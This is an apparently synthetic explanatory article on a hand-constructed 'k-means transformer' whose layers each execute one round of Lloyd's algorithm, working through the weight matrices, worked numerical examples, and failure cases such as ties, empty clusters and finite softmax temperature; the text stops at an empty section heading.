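# Transformer weights set by hand to run k-means clustering exactly, and what they show about mechanism

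## Lloyd's algorithm, the parts of a transformer, and weights set by hand

k-means clustering is the task of sorting a set of points into k groups so that each point lies close to the center of its group. Researchers in fields from biology to economics use it to find structure in data that nobody has labeled. The usual method, Lloyd's algorithm, takes only a few lines of code. A transformer is the neural network design behind today's large language models. Its behavior depends on its weights, a large collection of numbers that normally come out of training on data.

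In *Transformer Circuits Can Realize Clustering Algorithms*, Clarkson, Horesh and colleagues (2025) at IBM Research and MIT set a transformer's weights by hand, instead of training them, so that each layer carries out one round of Lloyd's algorithm exactly. They call this model the k-means transformer. Because every number in it has a known purpose, it is a rare case of a transformer whose workings are completely clear. It is less clear how much such a model can tell us about trained transformers.

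### The k-means objective and Lloyd's algorithm

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the points, each a vector of d numbers, and let c₁, …, cₖ be the centers. The k-means objective is

L = Σᵢ minⱼ ‖xᵢ − cⱼ‖²

that is, the squared distance from each point to its nearest center, added up over all points. Lower is better.

Lloyd's algorithm starts with k centers and alternates between two steps. The assignment step assigns each point to its nearest center. The update step then moves each center to the mean of its assigned points. The algorithm stops when a round of both steps changes nothing, or after a fixed number of rounds.

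Stuart Lloyd of Bell Labs devised the procedure for pulse-code modulation, which transmits a signal as a series of voltages rounded to a few fixed levels. He needed to choose levels that kept the average squared rounding error small. *Least Squares Quantization in PCM* (Lloyd, 1982) calls the alternating procedure "Method I". Part of the work dates back to a 1957 conference talk.

Lloyd's voltages lie on a line, as do the four points in this example, which are 0, 1, 4 and 10. The example uses k = 2 and starts with centers at 0 and 1.

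| Centers | Points nearest the first center | Points nearest the second center | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1, 4, 10 | 0 + 0 + 9 + 81 = 90 |
| 0 and 5 | 0, 1 | 4, 10 | 0 + 1 + 1 + 25 = 27 |
| 0.5 and 7 | 0, 1 | 4, 10 | 0.25 + 0.25 + 9 + 9 = 18.5 |

In the first round, the points 1, 4 and 10 join the second center, which moves to their mean, 5. The point 1 is now closer to the first center, at 0, than to the second, so it changes groups, and the centers move to 0.5 and 7. After that, no point changes groups and the algorithm stops.

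The objective can never rise along the way. The assignment step gives each point the smallest distance available. For the update step, take a group of m points with mean μ and any candidate center c. Then

Σ‖xᵢ − c‖² = Σ‖xᵢ − μ‖² + m‖μ − c‖²

so the mean is the best place for the center. For the group 1, 4, 10 with its center at 1, the identity reads 90 = 42 + 3 · 16, and moving the center to 5 removes the 48. Letting the point 1 switch groups takes off another 15, which leaves 27.

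The objective can stop falling before it reaches its minimum. The best grouping of these four points is {0, 1, 4} and {10}, with an objective of about 8.67, less than half of what the algorithm reached. Starting from centers 0 and 10, Lloyd's algorithm finds this grouping in a single round. Starting from 0 and 1, it stops with centers at 0.5 and 7, because no point is closer to the other center than to its own. Lloyd warned that the method may settle in one of several local minima, only one of which is the minimum sought.

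No fast method is known that always avoids this. Dasgupta (2008), in *The hardness of k-means clustering*, proved that finding the best grouping is NP-hard even for k = 2, so a method that was fast on every input would also yield fast methods for a large family of problems that have no known fast method. The proof needs a number of dimensions that grows with the number of points. Points on a line are an easy case, and Grønlund, Larsen and colleagues (2017), in *Fast Exact k-Means, k-Medians and Bregman Divergence Clustering in 1D*, compare several exact algorithms for it. The four-point example therefore shows a weakness of Lloyd's algorithm and is not evidence of how hard the problem is. The k-means transformer is "exact" in the sense that it matches Lloyd's algorithm, even when the algorithm ends at a clustering that is not the best one.

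### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on tokens. In a language model, a token starts as a piece of text, which the first layer turns into a vector. The k-means transformer has no text, so "token" here means a vector, with one for each data point and each center. A layer takes in a list of tokens and outputs an updated list of the same length.

Attention is the operation that moves information between tokens. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, set out the standard formulas, which use three matrices, Q, K and V. Suppose a token x is to receive information from tokens z₁, …, zₘ. The matrix Q turns x into a query, Qx. The matrix K turns each zⱼ into a key, Kzⱼ, and V turns it into a value, Vzⱼ. Query and key together give a score:

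sⱼ = (Qx) · (Kzⱼ)

The dot denotes the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. A query (1, 0) scores 1 against the key (1, 0) and 0 against the key (0, 1). (The standard formula also divides by a constant, which Q can absorb.) The scores then become positive weights wⱼ that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values, Σⱼ wⱼVzⱼ. Q and K therefore determine how much weight each input gets, and V determines the value it contributes. With values 10 and 20 and weights 0.75 and 0.25, the output is 12.5.

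Clarkson and colleagues instead use distance-based attention in part of their model. The score is the negative squared distance −‖Qx − Kzⱼ‖², which suits clustering because it is highest for the key nearest to the query.

The function that turns scores into weights is the softmax:

wⱼ = exp(γsⱼ) / Σₗ exp(γsₗ)

The inverse temperature γ controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest score. In the example, the point 4 has negative squared distances of −12.25 and −9 to the final centers 0.5 and 7. With γ = 0.1, the weights on these centers are about 0.42 and 0.58. With γ = 1, they are about 0.04 and 0.96. With γ = 10, the weight on the farther center is less than one part in a hundred trillion. A transformer needs no separate setting for γ, since multiplying both Q and K by √γ has the same effect.

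As γ goes to infinity, the softmax becomes the limiting softmax, on which the exact result depends. The limiting softmax gives all the weight to the highest score, or splits it equally among scores tied for highest. For instance, the scores (1, 0, 1, −2) give the weights (½, 0, ½, 0). The equal split matters as much as the sharpness, because it lets the same rule select a single value or average several. If the values are the points 0, 1, 4 and 10 and their scores are 0, 1, 1 and 1, the weights are 0, ⅓, ⅓ and ⅓, and the output is 5, the mean of the last three points.

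Theorists also call the limiting softmax "averaging hard attention" to distinguish it from "unique hard attention", which breaks ties by choosing one position. Both are idealizations, and Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that only the ordinary softmax is widely used.

Attention is called self-attention when the tokens that receive information and those that supply it belong to the same group, and cross-attention when they belong to different groups. The original transformer of 2017 had two such groups, an encoder for the input and a decoder for the output. The k-means transformer keeps the data points in the encoder and the centers in the decoder, so attention between points and centers is cross-attention in both directions.

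What a layer computes does not replace the token. The layer adds its output to what was there before:

x ← x + f(x)

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output. This helps information survive through many layers, but it makes overwriting a number harder. The second center in the example has to go from 1 to 5. If the layer outputs 5, the result is 6. It has to output 4 instead, or output a −1 along with the 5 to cancel the old value, as the k-means transformer does.

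After attention, a standard layer applies a feed-forward block to each token separately:

ff(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here W₁ and W₂ are matrices, b₁ and b₂ are vectors, and ReLU replaces negative entries with zero. Attention takes weighted averages, and the feed-forward block can apply a nonlinear function to the result. For example, two ReLUs are enough to compute an absolute value, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

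Finally, normalization rescales each token. The common form, layer normalization, subtracts the mean of the token's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a scale and a shift that training normally sets. For example, a vector with two 1s and six 0s has mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.433, so before the scale and shift, its 1s become 1.73 and its 0s become −0.58. The basic k-means transformer uses neither normalization nor the feed-forward block.

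A transformer's layers run one after another, so each layer can carry out one round of a repeated algorithm, and ten layers can carry out ten rounds. The points and starting centers go in as tokens, and the final centers come out after a single forward pass, meaning one run through all the layers. The weights stay fixed throughout. This is in-context execution, in which the weights contain the algorithm and the input supplies the data, so a new data set requires no new training.

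### Setting the weights by hand

The numbers in Q, K, V and the other matrices usually come from training. They start out random, and an optimization procedure changes them little by little to reduce the model's errors on examples. A person chooses the examples and the measure of error, but not the weights. In a construction, a person instead starts from an algorithm, decides what each entry of a token should represent, and works out matrices that perform the algorithm's steps.

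*I made a transformer by hand (no training!)*, a post by the blogger vgel, describes a transformer with hand-set weights for a task small enough to follow in full. The model has to continue the sequence aabaabaab…, in which b follows aa, and a follows either ab or ba. Each token has eight entries, of which five mark the position, two mark the letter, and one is scratch space. vgel chose Q and K so that each position gets a score of 1024 with itself and with the position before it, and 0 with earlier ones. The softmax then gives the current and previous positions half the weight each. V turns the letter a into 1 and b into −1, so the attention output is ½ + ½ = 1 for the pair aa and ½ − ½ = 0 for a mixed pair. A last matrix converts the 1 into an entry of 1024 for the letter b, and the 0 into one of 1024 for the letter a.

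The second 1024 is needed because the residual connection keeps the old letter in the token with an entry of 1, which vgel chose to outweigh rather than cancel. vgel also dropped layer normalization, which kept turning 1s and 0s into awkward decimals, and the feed-forward block, which the task did not need. The finished model got all 27 test predictions right.

This model is readable because its maker decided what every entry means. Trained weights come with no such explanation, and mechanistic interpretability is the work of figuring out what they do. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* are exercises in it. Each one supplies a small trained network, such as one that outputs the largest number in a list, and the solver has to recover the algorithm. A construction starts from a known algorithm, but reverse-engineering trained weights may not yield one that a person would recognize.

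Lloyd's algorithm is faster and simpler as ordinary code than as a transformer. One reason to build the transformer is to find out whether the algorithm fits the architecture and what resources it needs. General theorems already imply that some transformer can carry out any computation given enough steps. But Clarkson and colleagues observe that the implementations that follow from these theorems take a lot of time and space, whereas theirs is small and fully written out.

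A construction also gives researchers something specific to look for in trained models. They can train the same architecture on clustering and compare its weight matrices with the hand-set ones, as other groups have done for other algorithms, including gradient descent. A hand-set model can also be used to test interpretability tools, because the purpose of every weight is known. If a tool misdescribes such a model, researchers have little reason to trust it on a trained one. Some researchers have written compilers that turn programs into weights automatically for this kind of testing.

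Fitting the architecture is a question of expressivity, which is whether some setting of the weights computes a given function. Learnability is whether training on a finite amount of data finds such a setting. The two can differ widely even on a simple task. In 2026 the researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos ran a contest for the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy, and ranked hand-coded and trained entries separately. At one stage the smallest hand-coded model had 10 parameters and the smallest trained one had 62. The contest page attributes the difference to the fact that hand-coded weights do not have to be ones that training could find.

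Sometimes training fails altogether. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that transformers can recognize regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can check, but also notes that transformers are hard to train on such tasks. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) see a general weakness in how theorists predict which tasks are easy for transformers. These predictions often rest on a handcrafted construction that training is not guaranteed to find.

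## How one transformer layer carries out one step of Lloyd's algorithm

The k-means transformer is also handcrafted, and its central theorem concerns only expressivity. Clarkson and colleagues prove in Theorem 2.1 that the model's T-th layer outputs exactly the centers that Lloyd's algorithm reaches after T rounds from the same start. This holds for any points and any starting centers, apart from special cases such as ties and empty clusters. The proof gives the weights explicitly, and they are simple enough to check by hand because every matrix is diagonal, with each diagonal entry equal to 0, 1 or −1.

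*Finding Clustering Algorithms in the Transformer Architecture* introduced the construction in June 2025 but left open whether training could find weights that cluster. Clarkson and colleagues added training experiments in the version published at ICML 2026, which they retitled *Transformer Circuits Can Realize Clustering Algorithms*. The hand-set weights are the same in both versions.

### What the tokens contain

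A program that runs Lloyd's algorithm has to store the points, the centers, and a list of which point belongs to which center. A transformer has nowhere to keep such a list except in its tokens. The construction therefore gives every token room for a position and for a cluster number:

point token: [x; y]

center token: [c; e]

The semicolon means that the two vectors are stacked vertically. The position, x or c, takes up d entries and the cluster number takes up k, so each token has d + k entries, which is the width of the model.

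Cluster numbers are one-hot vectors, which have a 1 in one entry and a 0 in all the others. With k = 5, (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) stands for cluster 3. The token for center j holds its own number, eⱼ, from the start. A point has no cluster yet, so its y starts as all zeros, and the first layer writes the point's label there. The layers update the points' labels and the centers' positions, leaving the points' positions and the centers' numbers fixed.

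The point tokens don't have the position codes that language models usually add to mark word order. The order of points in a data set has no meaning, and without these codes, shuffling the points doesn't change the resulting centers.

The points go into the encoder and the centers into the decoder. Clarkson and colleagues compare this to summarizing a text: a long text goes into the encoder and a short summary comes out of the decoder, much as many points go in and a few centers come out. In the standard design, cross-attention carries information only from the encoder to the decoder, as described in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, a survey of theoretical results by Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023). The k-means transformer also needs information to flow from the decoder to the encoder, because assigning each point to its nearest center requires information about the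 centers. Its encoder and decoder therefore have to take turns, layer by layer, whereas a standard encoder can finish all its layers before the decoder starts.

### The two updates and the twelve matrices

Let X stand for all the point tokens at the start of a layer, and C for all the center tokens. The layer computes new point tokens X′ and then new center tokens C′:

X′ = X + Dist(X, C; Q₁, K₁, V₁) + Dist(X, X; Q₂, K₂, V₂)

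C′ = C + Dot(C, X′; Q₃, K₃, V₃) + Dot(C, C; Q₄, K₄, V₄)

Dist and Dot both denote attention with the limiting softmax. Dist scores each query-key pair by negative squared distance, and Dot scores it by dot product. The first argument is the tokens that receive information and the second is the tokens that supply it, so Dist(X, C; …) passes information from the centers to the points. The X and C at the start of each right-hand side are the residual connections. The update of the centers uses X′, not X, so it works with the labels the points have just received.

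Two matrices are enough to write down all twelve. Let P be the matrix that keeps a token's position, which is its first d entries, and sets the other entries to zero. Let R be the matrix that keeps the remaining k entries, the cluster number, and sets the position to zero. On a point token, P gives [x; 0] and R gives [0; y]. The weights are then

Q₁ = K₁ = Q₂ = K₂ = P, V₁ = R, V₂ = −R

Q₃ = K₃ = Q₄ = K₄ = R, V₃ = P, V₄ = −P

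The points attend by matching positions and receive cluster numbers, while the centers attend by matching cluster numbers and receive positions. Other weights also work, because applying the same rotation to the queries and keys leaves every attention score unchanged.

### The four attention operations

Each layer begins with the assignment step, in which the points attend to the centers. The matrix P turns a point token into the query [x; 0] and the token of center j into the key [cⱼ; 0]. The score is the negative squared distance between query and key, −‖x − cⱼ‖², so it is highest for the nearest center. If that is center a, the limiting softmax gives it all the weight, and V₁ = R keeps its index but removes its position, so the point receives [0; eₐ].

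The points also attend to one another, with the same queries and keys. A point's distance to itself is zero, so its score with itself is 0, and its score with any point elsewhere is negative. All the weight therefore goes to the point itself, and V₂ = −R returns its current label with the sign reversed, [0; −y]. Adding everything up gives the new point token:

[x; y] + [0; eₐ] + [0; −y] = [x; eₐ]

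The old label has gone, the new one is in its place, and the position is as it was.

In the update step, the centers attend to the points. R turns the token of center j into the query [0; eⱼ] and the token of a point in cluster a into the key [0; eₐ]. The dot product of two one-hot vectors is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, so every point in cluster j scores 1 and every other point scores 0. If cluster j has m ≥ 1 points, the limiting softmax gives each of them a weight of 1/m. The values are the positions of the points, because V₃ = P, so the center receives [μⱼ; 0], where μⱼ is the mean of its points.

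Lastly, the centers attend to one another. No two centers have the same number, so each scores 1 with itself and 0 with the rest, and V₄ = −P returns its current position with the sign reversed. The new center token is

[cⱼ; eⱼ] + [μⱼ; 0] + [−cⱼ; 0] = [μⱼ; eⱼ]

The center is now at the mean of its points, and its number is unchanged. The layer's output tokens have the same format as its input tokens, so another layer with the same weights can carry out the next round. Repeating the argument for each layer proves the theorem.

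| Part of the k-means transformer | Operation in Lloyd's algorithm |
|---|---|
| Cross-attention from points to centers (Q₁, K₁, V₁) | Find the nearest center and write its number into the point |
| Self-attention among points (Q₂, K₂, V₂) | Erase the point's old label |
| Cross-attention from centers to points (Q₃, K₃, V₃) | Compute the mean of the points in each cluster |
| Self-attention among centers (Q₄, K₄, V₄) | Erase the center's old position |
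| Residual connections | Carry the points' positions and the centers' numbers into the next round |
| One layer | One assignment step and one update step |
| T layers | T rounds |

Each layer labels the points before it moves the centers, so the labels it outputs are based on the old centers. If the algorithm has not converged by the last layer, some labels in the final tokens may be one iteration out of date. Applying the first half of another layer would update them.

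### Why the same softmax selects and averages

The limiting softmax can either select one value or average several, so a layer can use it for both steps of Lloyd's algorithm. In the assignment step, it acts as an argmin, finding the position of the smallest distance in a list. In the update step, all the points in a cluster tie with a score of exactly 1, so the softmax averages them.

Clarkson and colleagues illustrate this with nine points and three centers. The scores put points 1, 4, 8 and 9 in cluster 1, points 2, 3 and 6 in cluster 2, and points 5 and 7 in cluster 3. The assignment step produces a table of zeros and ones with a row for each center and a column for each point. The transpose of this table is the table of scores for the update step. A second limiting softmax changes the ones into quarters for cluster 1, thirds for cluster 2 and halves for cluster 3, which are the weights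 needed to compute the three means.

When all scores are 0 or 1, the limiting softmax just divides each score by the sum of all the scores. Unique hard attention would not work, because each center would move to just one of its points.

Dot products between positions cannot replace distance-based scores for finding the nearest center. The point 1 has a dot product of 0.5 with a center at 0.5 and of 7 with a center at 7, so it would join the center at 7, which is much farther away. A version of the construction that uses only dot products needs extra entries in each token. For matching cluster numbers, however, distance-based scores would work as well as dot products, with 0 for equal numbers and −2 for different ones.

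### Two layers on the four-point example

The points 0, 1, 4 and 10, with starting centers at 0 and 1, lie on a line and form two clusters. So d = 1, k = 2, and every token has three entries. The twelve matrices take only four different forms:

```
Q₁ = K₁ = Q₂ = K₂ = V₃ = P        Q₃ = K₃ = Q₄ = K₄ = V₁ = R

        1   0   0                         0   0   0
        0   0   0                         0   1   0
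        0   0   0                         0   0   1

        V₄ = −P                           V₂ = −R

       −1   0   0                         0   0   0
        0   0   0                         0  −1   0
        0   0   0                         0   0  −1
```

The point tokens start as (0; 0, 0), (1; 0, 0), (4; 0, 0) and (10; 0, 0), and the center tokens as (0; 1, 0) and (1; 0, 1). In the first layer, the points attend to the centers with these scores:

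| | Point 0 | Point 1 | Point 4 | Point 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the center at 0 | 0 | −1 | −16 | −100 |
| Score with the center at 1 | −1 | 0 | −9 | −81 |
| Cluster number received | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The scores of the points with one another are

```
             0     1     4    10

    0        0    −1   −16  −100
    1       −1     0    −9   −81
    4      −16    −9     0   −36
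   10     −100   −81   −36     0
```

The highest score in each column is the 0 on the diagonal, so each point receives the negative of its own label. All the labels are still (0, 0), so this first subtraction changes nothing. The point tokens become (0; 1, 0), (1; 0, 1), (4; 0, 1) and (10; 0, 1).

The centers now compare their numbers with these labels. For the first center the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and it receives the position 0. For the second they are 0, 1, 1 and 1, which become weights of 0, ⅓, ⅓ and ⅓, and it receives the position 5. Among themselves, the centers have the scores

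```
              center 1   center 2

  center 1        1          0
  center 2        0          1
```

so each center receives its own position with the sign reversed:

| Center token before | From its points | From itself | Center token after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0; 1, 0) | (0; 0, 0) | (0; 0, 0) | (0; 1, 0) |
| (1; 0, 1) | (5; 0, 0) | (−1; 0, 0) | (5; 0, 1) |

The second layer uses the same twelve matrices. The centers are now at 0 and 5, and the scores for the assignment step are

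| | Point 0 | Point 1 | Point 4 | Point 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the center at 0 | 0 | −1 | −16 | −100 |
| Score with the center at 5 | −25 | −16 | −1 | −25 |
| Cluster number received | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The scores of the points with one another are the same as before, because the points have not moved. This time, though, there are labels to erase:

| Point token before | From the nearest center | From itself | Point token after |
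|---|---|---|---|
| (0; 1, 0) | (0; 1, 0) | (0; −1, 0) | (0; 1, 0) |
| (1; 0, 1) | (0; 1, 0) | (0; 0, −1) | (1; 1, 0) |
| (4; 0, 1) | (0; 0, 1) | (0; 0, −1) | (4; 0, 1) |
| (10; 0, 1) | (0; 0, 1) | (0; 0, −1) | (10; 0, 1) |

The point 1 has changed clusters. The first center now has scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0 with the points and receives the mean of 0 and 1. The second has scores of 0, 0, 1 and 1 and receives the mean of 4 and 10:

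| Center token before | From its points | From itself | Center token after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0; 1, 0) | (0.5; 0, 0) | (0; 0, 0) | (0.5; 1, 0) |
| (5; 0, 1) | (7; 0, 0) | (−5; 0, 0) | (7; 0, 1) |

Lloyd's algorithm also reached 0.5 and 7 after two rounds. A third layer would leave every token as it is.

### Why each layer has to erase

Half of the attention operations in a layer only remove old values, which the residual connections would otherwise keep.

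Suppose the points' old labels were not erased. In the second layer, the labels of 0, 1, 4 and 10 would add up to (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 2). The first center would then have scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0. The limiting softmax would give all the weight to the point 0, and the center would stay at 0 instead of moving to 0.5. The second center would have scores of 0, 1, 2 and 2, so it would move to 7. The point 1 would count toward neither center, and more layers would not help, because its score with the first center would always be one lower than that of the point 0.

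Another way to avoid this problem is to change the residual connection, as *Deep Delta Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does. Each attention or feed-forward block computes a direction in the token, reads the current value along that direction, and moves it some fraction β of the way toward a target. With β = 1, the target replaces the old value. For example, a center at 1 with a target of 5 moves to 1 + 1 · (5 − 1) = 5, without a separate operation to erase the old value.

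In tests on small language models, the simplest version of the design had an error of 2.8482 on text held back from training, against 2.8543 for an ordinary transformer. Removing only the erasing term raised the error to 2.8608, which is worse than the ordinary transformer. The differences are small and each number comes from a single training run, but the results suggest that erasing can be useful in trained models as well.

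In the k-means transformer, the attention operation that erases the old label and the one that writes the new label both start from the tokens as they were before the update, and the layer then adds their outputs. If the operations ran one after the other, the erasing would have to come first, because erasing second would subtract the new label along with the old one and leave the slot empty.

Starting the labels at zero, however, is only a convenience, because the first layer would erase any other starting labels.

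### How large the model is

Clarkson and colleagues add a corollary that a transformer of size O(d + k) can run Lloyd's algorithm, meaning that the size grows at most in proportion to d + k. Both the width, which is exactly d + k, and the number of nonzero weights meet this bound. P has d nonzero entries and R has k. Six of the twelve matrices are P or −P and six are R or −R, if V₁ and V₂ are swapped with V₃ and V₄ in the count, so there are 6(d + k) nonzero weights in total.

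 In the four-point example, that makes 18 nonzero weights.

Computers usually store a matrix's zeros along with its other entries, so each matrix has (d + k)² entries and the twelve together have 12(d + k)², or 108 in the example. Park, Clarkson and colleagues (2026) measure the model this way in *Leaner Transformers Can Easily Learn to Cluster*, which presents a smaller version. The difference between the total entries and the nonzero weights grows quickly with the number of clusters. For 32-dimensional points and 1,000 clusters, the construction has 6,192 nonzero weights, while the full matrices have about 12.8 million entries. The larger number is the relevant one for training, which has to adjust every entry because the positions of the zeros are not known in advance.

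Neither number depends on how many points there are or how many rounds the model runs, so the same matrices work for any number of points, and every layer can reuse them. Changing the number of dimensions or clusters changes the size of the matrices but not their pattern.

The k-means transformer is small, as the corollary states, but it is not fast, because it computes more scores than Lloyd's algorithm needs. Lloyd's algorithm compares each point with each center, which takes nk distances per round. The transformer also compares each point with every point, which takes n² more. With 10,000 points and five clusters, it computes 100 million scores on top of the 50,000, only to establish that each point is closest to itself.

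### Ten layers on 10,000 points

The theorem assumes an infinite γ, which no computer can use, so Clarkson and colleagues also ran the model with a large finite value, γ = 10,000. They programmed it in PyTorch, a neural network library, with ten layers and k = 5, and gave it 10,000 points in two dimensions. Each token had seven entries.

Each layer matched the corresponding round of Lloyd's algorithm, run for ten rounds on the same data. The k-means objective fell in the same way, the five centers moved along the same paths, and the points ended up in the same clusters.

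For computing the means, a γ of 10,000 works as well as an infinite one. Points in a cluster score 1 and all others score 0, so a point outside the cluster gets e^(−10,000) times the weight of a point inside it, which a computer rounds to zero. Squared distances from a point to two centers can differ by much less than 1, but even a difference of 0.01 leaves the farther center with less than one part in 10⁴³ of the weight. Only a point almost equally far from two centers would divide its weight noticeably between them.

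## Where the exact match breaks: ties, empty clusters and finite precision

Clarkson and colleagues state Theorem 2.1 for any points and any starting centers, but ties and empty clusters are exceptions. They do not discuss these cases or repeated points. The twelve matrices determine what the model does in each case, so a few points on a line are enough to derive the results by hand.

### Ties between centers

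If the points are 0, 2 and 4 and the centers are at 0 and 4, the point 2 has a score of −4 with each center. The limiting softmax therefore splits its weight equally between the two clusters, and the points' labels are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1).

In the update step, the first center has scores of 1, ½ and 0 with the three points. Only the highest score counts, so the center stays at 0. Likewise, the second center stays at 4. Neither mean includes the point 2. Further layers give the same result because the centers haven't moved.

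Lloyd's algorithm has to assign the tied point to one cluster. If it breaks ties in favor of the first cluster, that cluster contains the points 0 and 2, whose mean is 1, and the centers end up at 1 and 4. The objective is then 2, compared with 4 for the transformer's centers.

A tie can even raise the objective, which Lloyd's algorithm never does. For the same points, with centers at 1 and 3, the objective is 3. The point 2 is again halfway between the centers, so it is left out of both averages. The centers move to 0 and 4, and the objective rises to 4.

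A tied point still counts toward a center's update if that center has no better match. For example, with points at 0 and 3 and centers at 1 and 5, the point at 3 is equally far from both centers. Its score of ½ is the second center's highest score for any point, so that center moves to 3.

A small change to one matrix would break ties. In this two-cluster example, K₁ has diagonal entries 1, 0 and 0. Changing the last entry to 0.1 adds 0.01 to every squared distance to the second center, so a tied point goes to the first. But a point closer to the second center by less than 0.01 in squared distance would then get the wrong label.

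*Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same tie-breaking method for transformers that read strings of symbols. Unequal scores there differ by at least 1, so a tie-breaking term of at most ½ cannot reverse their order. Unequal squared distances between arbitrary points can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, so they lack this guarantee.

In the proof for their smaller version, Park and colleagues assume that every point has a single nearest center. Exact ties have probability zero when the data are measured on a continuous scale and the starting centers are random data points. They are much more likely in whole-number data such as survey answers or pixel brightness.

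### Clusters without points

The running example has points at 0, 1, 4 and 10. If the centers start at 0 and 30, every point is closer to the first center, so every label is (1, 0) and the second cluster is empty.

The first center scores 1 with all four points and moves to their mean, 3.75. The second center scores 0 with all four, so its scores are also tied for highest. The limiting softmax again gives each point a quarter of the weight, and the second center moves to 3.75 as well.

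The two centers can never separate again. Every point is equally far from both and gets the label (½, ½), so both centers have the same scores and receive the same mean. This leaves the model with one cluster and an objective of 60.75. Any two centers that coincide stay together for the same reason, including two that start in the same place.

The mean of an empty cluster is undefined, so a program for Lloyd's algorithm needs a rule for this case. One rule leaves the center where it is, which here also gives an objective of 60.75. Another moves the empty cluster's center to the point farthest from its assigned center, which is 10 in this example. One more round then finds the best grouping, {0, 1, 4} and {10}, with an objective of about 8.67.

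With three or more clusters, the transformer can improve the result by moving an empty cluster's center to the mean of all the points. Suppose the points are 0, 1, 4 and 10, and the centers start at 0, 9 and 30. In the first round, the first two centers move to 5/3 and 10, and the third, which has no points, moves to the overall mean, 3.75. In the second round, the third center is the nearest to the point 4 and moves there, while the first center moves to 0.5. The objective falls to 0.5. If the third center had stayed at 30, its cluster would have remained empty.

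Theorem 2.1 omits a condition it needs, that no round of Lloyd's algorithm produces an empty cluster. Park and colleagues include this condition in their own theorem. The gap is in a lemma that Clarkson and colleagues state without proof. The lemma gives each of the m points in a cluster a weight of 1/m and every other point a weight of zero. For an empty cluster, all the weights would be zero, which is impossible because softmax weights always sum to 1.

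Clarkson and colleagues define the new center as the position that minimizes the sum of squared distances to the cluster's points. For an empty cluster, that sum is zero wherever the center goes, so 3.75 is as valid as any other position. One could argue that the theorem therefore holds on a literal reading, but Lloyd's algorithm then has no single output for the transformer to match.

### Repeated points

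In the proof of the theorem, each point attends only to itself when it erases its old label. This step fails if two points are in the same place, because they are at distance zero from each other and each splits its attention weight equally between itself and the other.

The result is still correct. Two points in the same place have the same distances to all centers and therefore the same label, and the average of two equal labels is that label. Park and colleagues assume in their proof that all points are distinct, but the construction works without this assumption.

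The twins do need to start with equal labels, so setting all labels to zero at the start, otherwise only a convenience, matters here. If the twins started with (1, 0) and (0, 1), subtracting the average, (½, ½), from each would leave remainders of (½, −½) and (−½, ½), which no later layer would remove. If both twins belong to the second cluster, their labels come out as (½, ½) and (−½, 3/2). The second center then has a score of 3/2 with one twin and at most 1 with every other point, so it moves onto that twin regardless of the rest of its cluster.

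### Errors at finite γ

An ordinary softmax gives every point a nonzero weight, so each center is pulled slightly toward points outside its cluster. The first layer of the running example, where the centers start at 0 and 1, shows the size of the effect. We assume the points already have their correct labels and γ = 1 in the two attention operations that update the centers.

The second center's scores with the four points are 0, 1, 1 and 1. The softmax turns them into weights of about 0.109 for the point at 0 and 0.297 for each of the others, so the weighted average is 4.45 instead of 5. The center's old position, 1, is not fully erased either. The center puts 0.73 of its weight on itself and 0.27 on the other center, which is at 0, so it subtracts only 0.73. Adding the remaining 0.27 to 4.45 gives a new position of 4.72.

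The first center does much worse. It has only one point, and the three outsiders together get more than half the weight. The errors shrink quickly as γ grows:

| γ | First center (exact value 0) | Second center (exact value 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.35 | 4.72 |
| 5 | 0.092 | 4.995 |
| 10 | 0.0006 | 4.99997 |

For a cluster with m of the n points, the outsiders' share of the weight is

ε = (n − m) / (m·e^γ + n − m)

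and the average that the center receives is (1 − ε) times the mean of its own points plus ε times the mean of all the others. To keep ε below some tolerance δ, γ must be at least

ln((n − m)/m) + ln((1 − δ)/δ)

The required γ grows slowly. With δ = 0.001 and 10,000 points in five equal clusters, a γ of 8.3 is enough. A cluster with a single point needs 16.1, or 20.7 if there are a million points in total. If every cluster keeps its share of the points as n grows, the required γ does not change.

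### Why the points need a larger γ than the centers

Scores based on cluster numbers differ by 1, but squared distances can differ by any amount. Finding the nearest center reliably requires γ to be large compared with 1/g, where g is the difference between a point's squared distances to its nearest and second-nearest centers.

Erasing the old labels often requires a larger γ than finding the nearest center. Suppose the centers are at 0 and 10, and two of the points are at 4.9 and 5.1. For each of them g is 2, so a γ of 100 is enough to identify the nearest center with near certainty. But the squared distance between the two points is only 0.04, so at the same γ each point gives about 1.8% of its weight to the other when it erases its label.

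The first layer has no labels to erase. In the second, the update for the point 4.9 subtracts (0.982, 0.018) where it should subtract (1, 0), and the point's new label is (1.018, −0.018). The next softmax multiplies the score by 100 again, which turns an advantage of 0.018 into a factor of e^1.8, so the point counts about six times as much as an ordinary member of its cluster. With γ = 1,000 the effect disappears.

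Therefore, γ may have to grow much faster than log n. If points are spread evenly along a line of fixed length, neighbors are about 1/n apart, so their squared distance is about 1/n². For the two points on either side of a boundary to have negligible influence on each other, γ has to grow somewhat faster than n². In more dimensions, points are typically farther apart, so γ can grow more slowly.

A feed-forward block could repair slightly wrong labels before the centers use them. Yang and colleagues give a suitable function, built from two ReLUs:

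f(x) = 2 ReLU(x − ¼) − 2 ReLU(x − ¾)

The function f turns every value up to ¼ into 0 and every value from ¾ upward into 1, so (1.018, −0.018) becomes (1, 0). The residual connection adds the old label back to the block's output, so the block would also have to subtract that label. It would not resolve ties, because f(½) = ½.

### When small weights become exact zeros

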